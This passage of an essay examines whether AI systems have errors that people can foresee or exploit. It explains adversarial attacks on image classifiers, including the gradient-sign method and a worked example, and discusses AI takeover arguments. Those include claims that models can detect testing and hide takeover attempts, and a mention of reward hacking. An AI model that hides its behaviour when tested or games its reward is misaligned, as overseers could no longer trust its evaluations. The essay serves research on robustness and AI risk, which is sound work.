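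Human challengers test the "no exploit" prediction directly, and they may try ideas that a search program's designers left out. But they are slow, and in poker they may need hundreds of thousands of hands to tell a real exploit from luck. In Dota 2, they had four days to find one.

For a program too large to analyse completely, a tester could combine computer search with human play. She would give challengers a frozen copy of the program and time to search it with computers, then have them play a fixed number of new games without assistance. If they win by using a weakness they can describe, people with that preparation can exploit the program. To learn whether people could have found the weakness on their own, she would need a second group that never had the copy.

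## Adversarial examples against image classifiers that beat human accuracy

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. On the best-known test, classifiers have made fewer errors than people since 2015. But somebody with the right software can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly, by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. So classifiers may be more accurate than people on average without being efficient relative to them.

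### How classifiers passed people

The test comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, research groups competed each year on a subset with 1,000 categories. A classifier could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong only if none of the five was the official label. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017.

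The human error rate usually quoted beside these figures is about 5%, and it comes from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015), two people practised the task and then labelled test photographs. The first practised on 500 photographs and labelled another 1,500, with an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% on the same photographs for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The second practised on only 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%. They took about a minute per photograph, so the 2015 winner, ResNet, beat a careful person with roughly a working day's practice.

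People and GoogLeNet made different mistakes. The second person made twice as many errors as GoogLeNet but was right about 8 of the 15 photographs that GoogLeNet got wrong. In the larger sample, about 37% of the first person's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and 24% from not realizing that the right category was on the list. About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved very small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and 13% involved photographs with filters that distort the colours. None of the first person's errors happened because an object was small or thin. A tester who announced the rule "use the person's answer for small or thin objects" would probably have improved GoogLeNet's results on new photographs.

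Later work casts doubt on how far the classifiers' lead over humans extends. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs, now called ImageNetV2, by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Classifiers' accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on these unaltered photographs. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) then compared classifiers with five trained people on both sets. The people did equally well on both, and only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 10% higher on ImageNetV2.

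ImageNet's labels are also less reliable than they seemed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled a set of photographs that researchers use for testing and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, whereas Russakovsky's team had estimated only 0.3% for ImageNet. If the competition's photographs were similar, the 2017 winner must have included a wrong official label among its five guesses for nearly 10% of them. Many wrong labels are probably near misses, such as a similar species of bird, so those guesses may have been reasonable. But part of the classifiers' lead could come from learning the labellers' mistakes.

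### How a tiny change adds up

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change how a network classified a picture by adding a pattern too faint for people to see. The same altered pictures often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different pictures.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to calculate such a pattern:

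η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, stored as a list of numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue at each point, and y is its correct label. θ stands for the numbers inside the network, and J measures how badly the network does on this picture. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, is how fast J rises as each number in the picture rises. The attacker uses only the gradient's signs, adding ε to a number if raising it increases J and subtracting ε if lowering it does, so no number changes by more than ε.

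To see why this works, suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs in pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Each picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, either +0.0001 or −0.0001, and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means "cat" and one below zero means "dog". One photograph of a dog scores −5.

Now raise every number that has a positive weight by 1, and lower every number that has a negative weight by 1. (Ignore the few that are already at 0 or 255.) Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add

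150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 15

The score rises to about +10. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), its probability that the picture shows a cat goes from 0.7% to more than 99.99%.

Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because most of them cancel out. If we raise or lower each number by 1 at random, the score typically moves by 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.04. The attacker's changes move it almost 400 times as far. This is why the faint noise in an ordinary photograph rarely causes such errors.

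Real networks do more than add up weighted numbers, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this for the same attack to work. One network they tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The notes *Adversarial Examples* describe their most famous example, in which GoogLeNet went from 57.7% confidence that a picture showed a panda to 99.3% confidence that it showed a gibbon. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that this one-step attack produces an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, counting only the classifier's first guess.

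*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* lists several other causes that researchers have proposed, including sharp curves in the boundaries that a network draws between categories.

### Can people foresee the errors?

Correcting the classifier's answer for the panda takes no special skill. A person who sees the altered picture correctly says "panda" without needing to know that anyone has altered it or that the classifier will answer "gibbon".

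Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people a harder prediction task: they said that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked people to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were *fooling images*, patterns that look meaningless to people but that a classifier confidently labels as a familiar object. In the first experiment, people saw 48 fooling images, each with the machine's label and one taken at random from another image. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

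Later experiments used harder choices and other kinds of pictures. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was always above 80%. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often, on average, people's guesses matched the machine's label.

| Pictures | Choices | People above chance | Average match | Match by chance |
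|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 pictures for each label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
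| Solid objects with an altered texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most for the 335 people who chose from 48 labels. None of them matched the machine on even half the images. Anyone who matched it on 2 of the 48 images counted as doing better than chance, and so did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded people would have scored 45% by this method.

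Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were using colour or shape to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this with ten of the same images, including a bright orange curve that the network labels "volcano". People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three other labels were random. When the other labels fitted the picture about as well (for the curve, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"), that fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With new static-like images that the researchers generated, people did no better than chance.

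So people are usually poor at guessing which wrong label a machine will choose. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. The two teams disagree about whether people and networks see in similar ways, and people's poor guesses matter for that question. They matter much less for efficiency, because someone who can't guess that a classifier will label a patch of static "robin" still knows that it doesn't show a robin.

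Zhou and Firestone point out that these classifiers have to pick a label from their list, even if none fits. This explains the wrong labels but not the high confidence. A classifier with 1,000 labels could give each a probability of 0.1%, but the network in the volcano experiment gave a single label more than 99% for each of the ten images. A person could predict that this confidence will be far too high.

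#### Do the same changes sway people?

If the alterations misled people too, people could not correct the machine's errors. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 by showing people altered photographs for about a fifteenth of a second. They had designed the alterations to fool networks even after the images passed through a model of the human retina. People became slightly more likely to mistake a cat for a dog when the alteration pushed networks towards "dog". According to Dujmović and colleagues, people's accuracy fell by less than 10%.

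Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255, they chose the picture altered towards the category named in the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time.

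The effect on people is probably real, since it appeared in several experiments and grew with the size of the alterations. But it is far too weak to stop them from correcting a classifier's mistakes. When asked what a single picture showed, people made relatively few errors even when each pixel value was changed by up to 16 out of 255.

### How well defences work

The most common defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers include altered pictures in a network's training. They judge the network by its robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, with robust accuracy measured using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

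| Test | Largest change allowed | Best robust accuracy | That network on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 categories) | 8 out of 255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 categories) | 8 out of 255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories, first guess only) | 4 out of 255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

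The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, defended networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from differences in design and training data.

The newest network in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so today's best scores may be higher. The comparison also leaves out vision-language models, which handle text as well as pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks became more robust as their training sets grew. That is a reason to expect vision-language models to do better, because developers train them on far more pictures, but attackers might still fool them easily.

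No defence should be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because some alterations make pictures hard for people to classify too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a test in which people labelled the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 pictures that a leading defended network had misclassified. People's accuracy was 25% lower on these than on the unaltered originals. The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid, which leaves 1,902 valid pictures that the network got wrong, or about 19% of the 10,000 in the test set. They estimated average human accuracy on altered pictures at about 90%, roughly 15 points above the best network in the table.

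This comparison favours people because the attackers tailored the alterations to the network. Nobody can calculate a gradient for a human brain, so we don't know how well people would do against an attack tailored equally well to them. This unfairness doesn't affect the efficiency claim, which is only about whether people can foresee the classifier's errors.

### The case against efficiency, and four replies

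Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary photographs and 62% of altered ones, while a person mislabels 5% of each. Replacing all the classifier's answers with the person's would improve the results only if more than 5% of the pictures were altered. She would do better to keep the classifier's answers on dog breeds and override it only when it names something that plainly isn't in the picture. This would correct most of its errors on altered pictures and do little harm on the rest. She can state this rule in advance, and she sees the same picture as the classifier.

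Adversarial examples seem to clearly refute "no foreseeable error". A defender of the efficiency claim could object to how attackers make the pictures, the choice of pictures or system, or the assumption that the classifier's answer is a mistake.

#### "The attacker used the classifier's internals"

An attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the gradient, and nobody could work out 150,528 changes by looking at a panda. A defender of the efficiency claim can therefore fairly say that finding the altered picture demonstrates what a computer can do with the weights, not human foresight. That objection doesn't apply to correcting the label, which a person does without using the weights.

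Attackers can also fool a classifier without access to its internals. Zhou and Firestone used fooling images produced by an evolutionary algorithm. This kind of algorithm randomly varies a picture and keeps the variations that raise the classifier's confidence, so it needs only the classifier's output. An attacker can also design an alteration on one network and use it on another, which is how Veerabadran's team got the 85.3% figure.

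Zhou and Firestone note, though, that a slight rotation or change of size usually restores the correct label when the alterations are very faint. More visible alterations can survive such changes. Zhou and Firestone describe a colourful sticker that makes classifiers label a banana "toaster", and an orange whose altered texture makes a classifier label it "power drill" from several angles. A computer has to design the sticker, but anyone can put it next to a banana, just as Pelrine could use an attack on Go programs that a machine had found. Dujmović and colleagues mention attacks that only change a picture's colours or an object's pose, and a person could try some of those by hand.

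#### "Altered pictures are outside the domain"

A defender may limit the claim to unaltered photographs, if she does so before the test. As in Go, this limit makes less sense if the program has opponents, such as people trying to get banned pictures past a filter.

Even with this limit, the classifiers that Shankar and colleagues tested were inefficient relative to trained people. Anyone could have improved on the best model of 2020, especially on ImageNetV2, by deciding in advance to use a trained person's answers for objects. Current models may have closed the gap, but knowing an old classifier's mistakes may still help someone predict a new one's. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an analysis implying that the mistakes of more accurate models are mostly a subset of those made by less accurate ones.

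Training a classifier to resist artificial changes often doesn't help with natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models and found that robustness to changes such as added noise often carried over little or not at all to new kinds of photograph. Models also do much worse on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Taori and colleagues cite a check that found a substantial drop even after allowing for doubtful labels.

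Doubtful labels explain part of the evidence against classifiers. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes some of the drop on ImageNetV2 to photographs with several valid labels. If a photograph shows a desk with a lamp on it, a classifier that answers "desk" is marked wrong if the official label is "lamp". In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), people chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs. But Shankar and colleagues had people record multiple labels for each photograph before any scoring, and the classifiers still did worse on ImageNetV2.

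Collections of "hard" photographs need even more caution. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and its answers don't match the labels on another 40 because those labels are wrong. In a set made from all 100 apparent failures, 40% of the labels will be wrong. This seems to happen in practice. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a set that earlier models had failed on, are mislabeled. Before counting a photograph as an error, a tester should have people check its label without seeing the classifier's answer.

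#### "A classifier has no goal"

A classifier doesn't choose between strategies, so "no better choice" doesn't apply to it, and its failures can't show that a system that plans would miss a plan people can see. I think this reply is correct, but it doesn't address the claim about estimates. A classifier's probabilities are estimates, and people can foresee that some of them will be badly wrong.

A classifier may be part of a system that has a goal. Zhou and Firestone give the example of someone altering a speed-limit sign so that a self-driving car reads 45 as 75 and accelerates. A passenger who reads the sign correctly can name a better action than accelerating. Someone who could cause this error at will would also have a way to exploit the car.

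#### "The classifier uses real patterns that people can't see"

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on "non-robust features", which Dujmović and colleagues describe as patterns that help predict the category but that a small change to the picture can disrupt. A defender of the efficiency claim might conclude that the classifier hasn't made a mistake and may have detected something true that people can't see, as a chess program may have seen the point of a move that looks like a blunder.

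We can check this by comparing the classifier's answer with the correct one, as we would check the chess move by playing on. The attacker made a barely visible change to a photograph of a panda, so the correct label is still "panda", not "gibbon". However useful the pattern is in ordinary photographs, it led the classifier to the wrong answer here.

Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers added a single pixel to each training picture, with a different pixel for each category. The networks learned to classify the pictures by that pixel and ignored everything else. This worked perfectly on the training pictures, but anyone who knew about the pixels could predict that a network would label a ship "frog" if the frog pixel were added to its picture.

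Ilyas's idea helps explain why an altered picture often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs could learn the same faint patterns. The slight effect on people in Veerabadran's experiments suggests that they may weakly detect these patterns too. If the patterns also help classifiers beat people on ordinary photographs, then classifiers use information that people don't, which would explain why they are more accurate on average. But a person who can't see the patterns can still correct a classifier when the patterns mislead it.

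The ImageNetV2 results also suggest that some of the patterns are specific to one collection of photographs rather than to the objects in them. A pattern shared by all photographs of lamps should work equally well on new ones. But the classifiers were less accurate on the new photographs, while the five people did as well as before.

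## What test results say about more capable systems

The systems tested so far are much weaker than those in arguments about superhuman AI, so a defender of the efficiency claim can accept every failure in Go, chess and image recognition and still say a more capable system would not fail. She may be right, but her answer is worth little unless she also predicts something about the systems in between.

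### The charge

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as untestable. Its thesis, as they summarize it, is that if developers keep using methods like today's, AIs will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

The critics ask for a theory of how AIs learn that also makes predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent AIs. They don't ask for evidence from a real superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable.

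Their main example is the friendliness of chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence about what the AIs want, because companies trained the chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot you eat the cookies. Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming, whenever something unexpected happens, that their theories had allowed for it all along.

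Critics made similar complaints about Yudkowsky's institute before the book was published. They asked why people who were nearly certain of a catastrophe offered so few new predictions about the years leading up to it.

Most of this is about what AIs will want, but the complaint applies equally to efficiency, which is about how well they estimate and choose. If only future systems are efficient, no result from a present system can count against the claim that they will be.

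### The replies

Yudkowsky and Soares generally answer that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps, as when we expect Stockfish to win without knowing its moves. *Resources for Part II*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the book's detailed story of human extinction "isn't a prediction" and warns readers not to get too fixated on one narrative. That is a fair defence of the story. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance, even if most of the other possible stories end equally badly.

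The general answer is also right, but it needs evidence. We can't say when an atom with a half-life of ten minutes will decay, but the chance that it survives for five hours is about one in a billion. We trust this forecast because physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of similar atoms. We trust Stockfish to win because strong programs have already beaten people in thousands of games. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences, so confidence about them has to come from a theory that has worked on weaker systems.

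Critics can reasonably judge Yudkowsky and Soares by their book, because they say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote it to cover their entire core argument. One commenter, under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the book isn't the best version of the argument and says that a discussion group found ways to improve its case.

S.K. defends the pair on different grounds in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong. S.K. argues that no known AI could survive without people or take over from them, so an AI would gain nothing by trying, and adds that the best current models can probably tell when somebody is testing them. If so, we should expect to see no takeover attempts whether or not the AIs are friendly, and their absence can't settle the dispute.

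A successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that people who reject the theory expected something else. AIs sometimes find ways to earn their reward without doing what their designers wanted, and people have credited Yudkowsky or his institute with predicting this. Another commenter on the forum disagrees, citing a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Anyone who had read that paper could have predicted similar behaviour from later AIs.

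### Three claims about efficiency

Test results look more or less damaging depending on which of these claims a person is defending:

1. Today's best systems are efficient relative to humans in their own domains.
2. As systems become more capable, they get closer to efficiency.
3. Some sufficiently capable future system will be efficient relative to humans.

The first claim is false as a general rule. KataGo and the best image classifiers outperform people on average but still make errors that people can exploit or correct. It does hold in a few domains, such as two-player limit hold'em, where Cepheus is almost impossible to exploit.

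These failures don't refute the second claim, because a better program than KataGo might have fewer weaknesses. Testing the claim requires comparing systems of different ability to see whether people find the stronger ones' errors harder to foresee, improve on or exploit.

No existing system can directly test the third claim. Someone who begins with the first claim can therefore retreat to the third after every failure, saying that the system wasn't capable enough. Written terms can settle other excuses but not this one, because she doesn't have to dispute the result.

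The failures should still lower her confidence somewhat. Suppose there are ten levels of AI ability, and she thinks there is a 5% chance for each level that systems first become efficient there, and a 50% chance that they don't become efficient at any of the ten. Researchers then test systems at the first five levels, and people find exploits in all of them. That leaves 25% for the remaining five levels against 50% for none of the ten, so her confidence in efficiency should fall from one half to one third.

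If she still says 50%, she must have moved the lost probability to higher levels after seeing the results. She can avoid this by writing down the levels and their probabilities beforehand. Even then, five failures in five tests only lower her probability to one third, so someone whose predictions have failed every test so far can reasonably keep taking the third claim seriously.

AIs' failures on hostile inputs count against efficiency but in favour of another part of Yudkowsky's case. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares cite AIs' strange behaviour on unusual, hostile inputs as a sign that training didn't produce the minds its designers intended. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect future AIs to work in settings where inputs are selected to cause trouble. S.K. points out that one such failure, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler",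 followed from an instruction written by the company's staff, not from an attack. Whoever is right about AIs' motives, an AI that people can reliably push into errors isn't efficient relative to those people, so anyone who cites these failures as evidence that AIs are alien can't ignore them when arguing that nobody will outwit an AI.

### Untestable, or only hard to test

The demand for testable claims owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. His favourite kind of example contrasts "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, with "there is a black swan somewhere", which no number of white swans can refute.

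Putting the whole burden of proof on one side of a dispute about the future lets the other side avoid weighing the evidence. A sceptic might say we should assume people can't build a superintelligence by 2100 until somebody builds one. But a believer could just as stubbornly treat superintelligence as achievable until the sceptic identifies an obstacle that no engineer could get round.

The statements "some future AI will be efficient relative to all humans" and "people will always be able to find a flaw" are both hard to refute with test results. Flaws in present systems don't refute the first, because it is about future systems, and failed searches for a flaw don't refute the second, because somebody might find one next month. Only a proof like the one for Cepheus could refute the second statement, and such proofs are available only for fairly small games. So neither statement should be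 accepted by default.

Some claims about more capable systems can't be tested today but could be refuted later. For example, we can't yet test the claim that "any Go program that beats the 2026 version of KataGo in 99% of games will resist a hundred professionals who study it for a year", but we know how to test it once somebody builds such a program. By contrast, no set of observations could contradict the claim that "an AI will be efficient one day", because it gives no date, domain or level of ability.

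A third reason some claims are hard to test is that the decisive test might kill the testers. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can test her forecast before the impact. She can say where the asteroid will appear in the sky next month, and if it isn't there, her forecast of an impact is probably wrong too. The second claim could provide a similar early test of the third. If people find that each more capable generation of AI has fewer foreseeable errors, that supports the forecast that some later generation will have none. If they don't, the forecast loses its main support, though it might still come true.

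### Do weaknesses become more expensive to find?

We can compare weaker and stronger systems in several of the earlier tests, and most of these comparisons support the second claim. Stockfish 15 solved more of the fortress positions than Stockfish 8, and the poker program Hyperborean was much harder to exploit in 2011 than in 2009. But between 2008 and 2009 Hyperborean became easier to exploit, even though it did better against Cepheus. Image classifiers support the claim less well, because developers made them robust partly by giving up accuracy on unaltered pictures. Larger training sets may reduce this loss of accuracy.

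A percentage of solved positions depends heavily on who chose the positions, so it's a poor measure for comparing very different systems. A better one is cost. Let C be the cost of building a system and E the cost of finding an exploit that works against it. Over a range of systems, a tester could fit

E = A × C^k

where A and k are numbers estimated from the data. If k is greater than 1, exploits become more expensive faster than the systems do. If k is less than 1, they become cheaper in comparison.

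Suppose one program costs $1 million to build and finding an exploit in it costs $100,000. A later program costs $100 million to build. If finding its first exploit costs $20 million, the exploit's cost has risen from 10% of the program's cost to 20%, and k is about 1.15. If finding it costs only $5 million, the share has fallen to 5%, and k is about 0.85.

The value of k that the efficiency claim requires depends on which humans the AI is compared with. A team with a fixed budget of $1 million could afford to break the first program but not the second, whichever value of k is correct. For the claim to hold relative to that team, exploits only need to keep getting more expensive. But if attackers' budgets grow in proportion to developers', a k of 0.85 means that attacks become more affordable with each generation. For a claim about all of humanity, which could spend a great deal on defending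 itself, k probably has to be above 1.

Nobody can calculate k from the Go experiments, because the researchers measured the compute used for the two attacks against different baselines. They compared the first attack with KataGo's whole training and the later one with the defence alone. Even with a consistent baseline, two cases would be too few.

An exploit found for $5 million shows that E is at most $5 million, because a cleverer search might have cost less. A failed $5 million search doesn't show that E is higher, since the search may have been in the wrong place, as the poker searches with too few bet sizes were. To estimate k, testers should therefore use the same methods on every system and keep trying new methods on the systems where they have found no exploit.

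A tester also has to count the cheapest attack, which may be one developed on a different system. Altered pictures and the ring attack have both worked on systems other than the ones they were designed for. If an exploit found on a small program works on a large one, attacking the large one costs almost nothing, however much its makers spent on it. Searching for exploits may also get cheaper as attackers get better AIs to search with, so a tester who recorded only the attacker's computing bill in dollars might mistake cheaper searching for weaker defences.

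### How long do predicted failures last?

People who expect an AI to fail at something are often right about the current version but wrong about a later one soon afterwards. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, in which players must work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans can solve every environment. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%.

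In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the puzzles in the same way. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

AI had not overtaken people at these puzzles. In March the models failed the outcome prediction almost completely, so they were not efficient, and their low scores are not evidence about whether superhuman systems have foreseeable errors. The test does provide a dated record of how long one large, publicly predicted failure lasted. On the standard harness, most of the gap between the models and a perfect score closed in about six months. Someone who predicted in March that AI models would still be doing badly in the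 autumn would have been wrong by that score, and even more wrong by the score on the other harness. Unless they had specified a harness, they could also have argued about which score counted.

We shouldn't expect every failure to disappear that quickly. Designers of such tests look for tasks that models do badly, which partly explains a very low first score. Once they publish the test, developers know what to improve and have a reason to work on it, whereas a weakness that nobody has noticed doesn't get this effort.

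Training has had more mixed results in fixing the failures of systems that already beat people. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original attack but not a retrained one, and training AlphaZero on some kinds of fortress hardly helped it with others. In both Go and chess, training mostly removed the errors that people had already pointed out.

For the second claim, whether people can keep finding new failures matters more than how long a particular failure lasts. A tester could measure this by giving a similar group of experts the same number of hours with each new system, asking them to list the types of case it will get wrong, and checking their lists on fresh cases. If the experts correctly name thirty types of error for one system, twelve for its successor and two for the system after that, the systems are getting closer to efficiency relative to those experts. If they correctly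 name thirty every time and only the types change, the developers are fixing errors without making the next ones harder to foresee.

The experts would have to know each system equally well. They will have had years to study an old design and perhaps a week with a new one, so a drop from thirty to twelve might only mean they needed more time.

### How much efficiency do the arguments need?

Arguments that AI could be dangerous may hold even if no AI becomes fully efficient, because, as Christiano pointed out, few of them depend on full efficiency. An AI with a large enough advantage would win an open conflict with people even if it weren't efficient, but the claim that *no* human plan could ever outwit it does depend on efficiency.

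The difference between these two arguments depends on how many attempts people get. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of anticipating any given human plan, and the plans differ enough that these chances are independent. If people can try only one plan, the AI will defeat them 95% of the time. If they can safely try twenty, the chance that it anticipates all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So an AI that fell well short of efficiency would be nearly as hard to stop as an efficient one if people had a single attempt, but much easier to stop if they had many.

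Real plans tend to resemble each other, and an AI that anticipates one will probably anticipate its close relatives, so twenty plans may be worth only three or four independent ones. Failed attempts may also be dangerous. If p is the chance that an attempt works and r is the chance that a failed one leaves people unable to try again, the chance that they ever succeed is

p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failure never prevents another attempt, repeated attempts will eventually succeed. If each failure has a 10% chance of preventing further attempts, the chance of ever succeeding drops to about 34%. If every failure is final, the chance is 5%.

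Yudkowsky and Soares think the real situation is close to the last of these. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they divide history into a time before an AI is able to kill everyone, when engineers can test their ideas, and a time after, when those ideas have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar intermediate stage, when people can notice and correct problems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that a tipping point could arrive suddenly and that we shouldn't expect to know in advance where it is.

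The Go results bear on this disagreement because what people learn before such a line would be useful after it only if weaknesses carry over from one system to the next. The ring attack carried over, but the earlier attack on KataGo playing without search failed once the program searched even a little. Someone who had practised only against the weaker version would have learned an attack that didn't work on the stronger one.

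Exploits are also less useful when people can't practise. The attackers of KataGo could play it as often as they liked, and losing used up only computing power. In OpenAI's public trial, humans first beat OpenAI Five after 459 games, so a trial limited to the first game would have included no human win. Practice also helps less when the opponent changes between attempts, as the professionals found when Libratus added replies to their unusual bets overnight.

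Winning also depends on what each side starts with. An AI that started with little money, few computers and no control over its own hardware would be at a disadvantage, like the chess engine Leela playing without a knight, and it might need to be far better than people at planning to win. Nobody knows how large a handicap such an AI could overcome.
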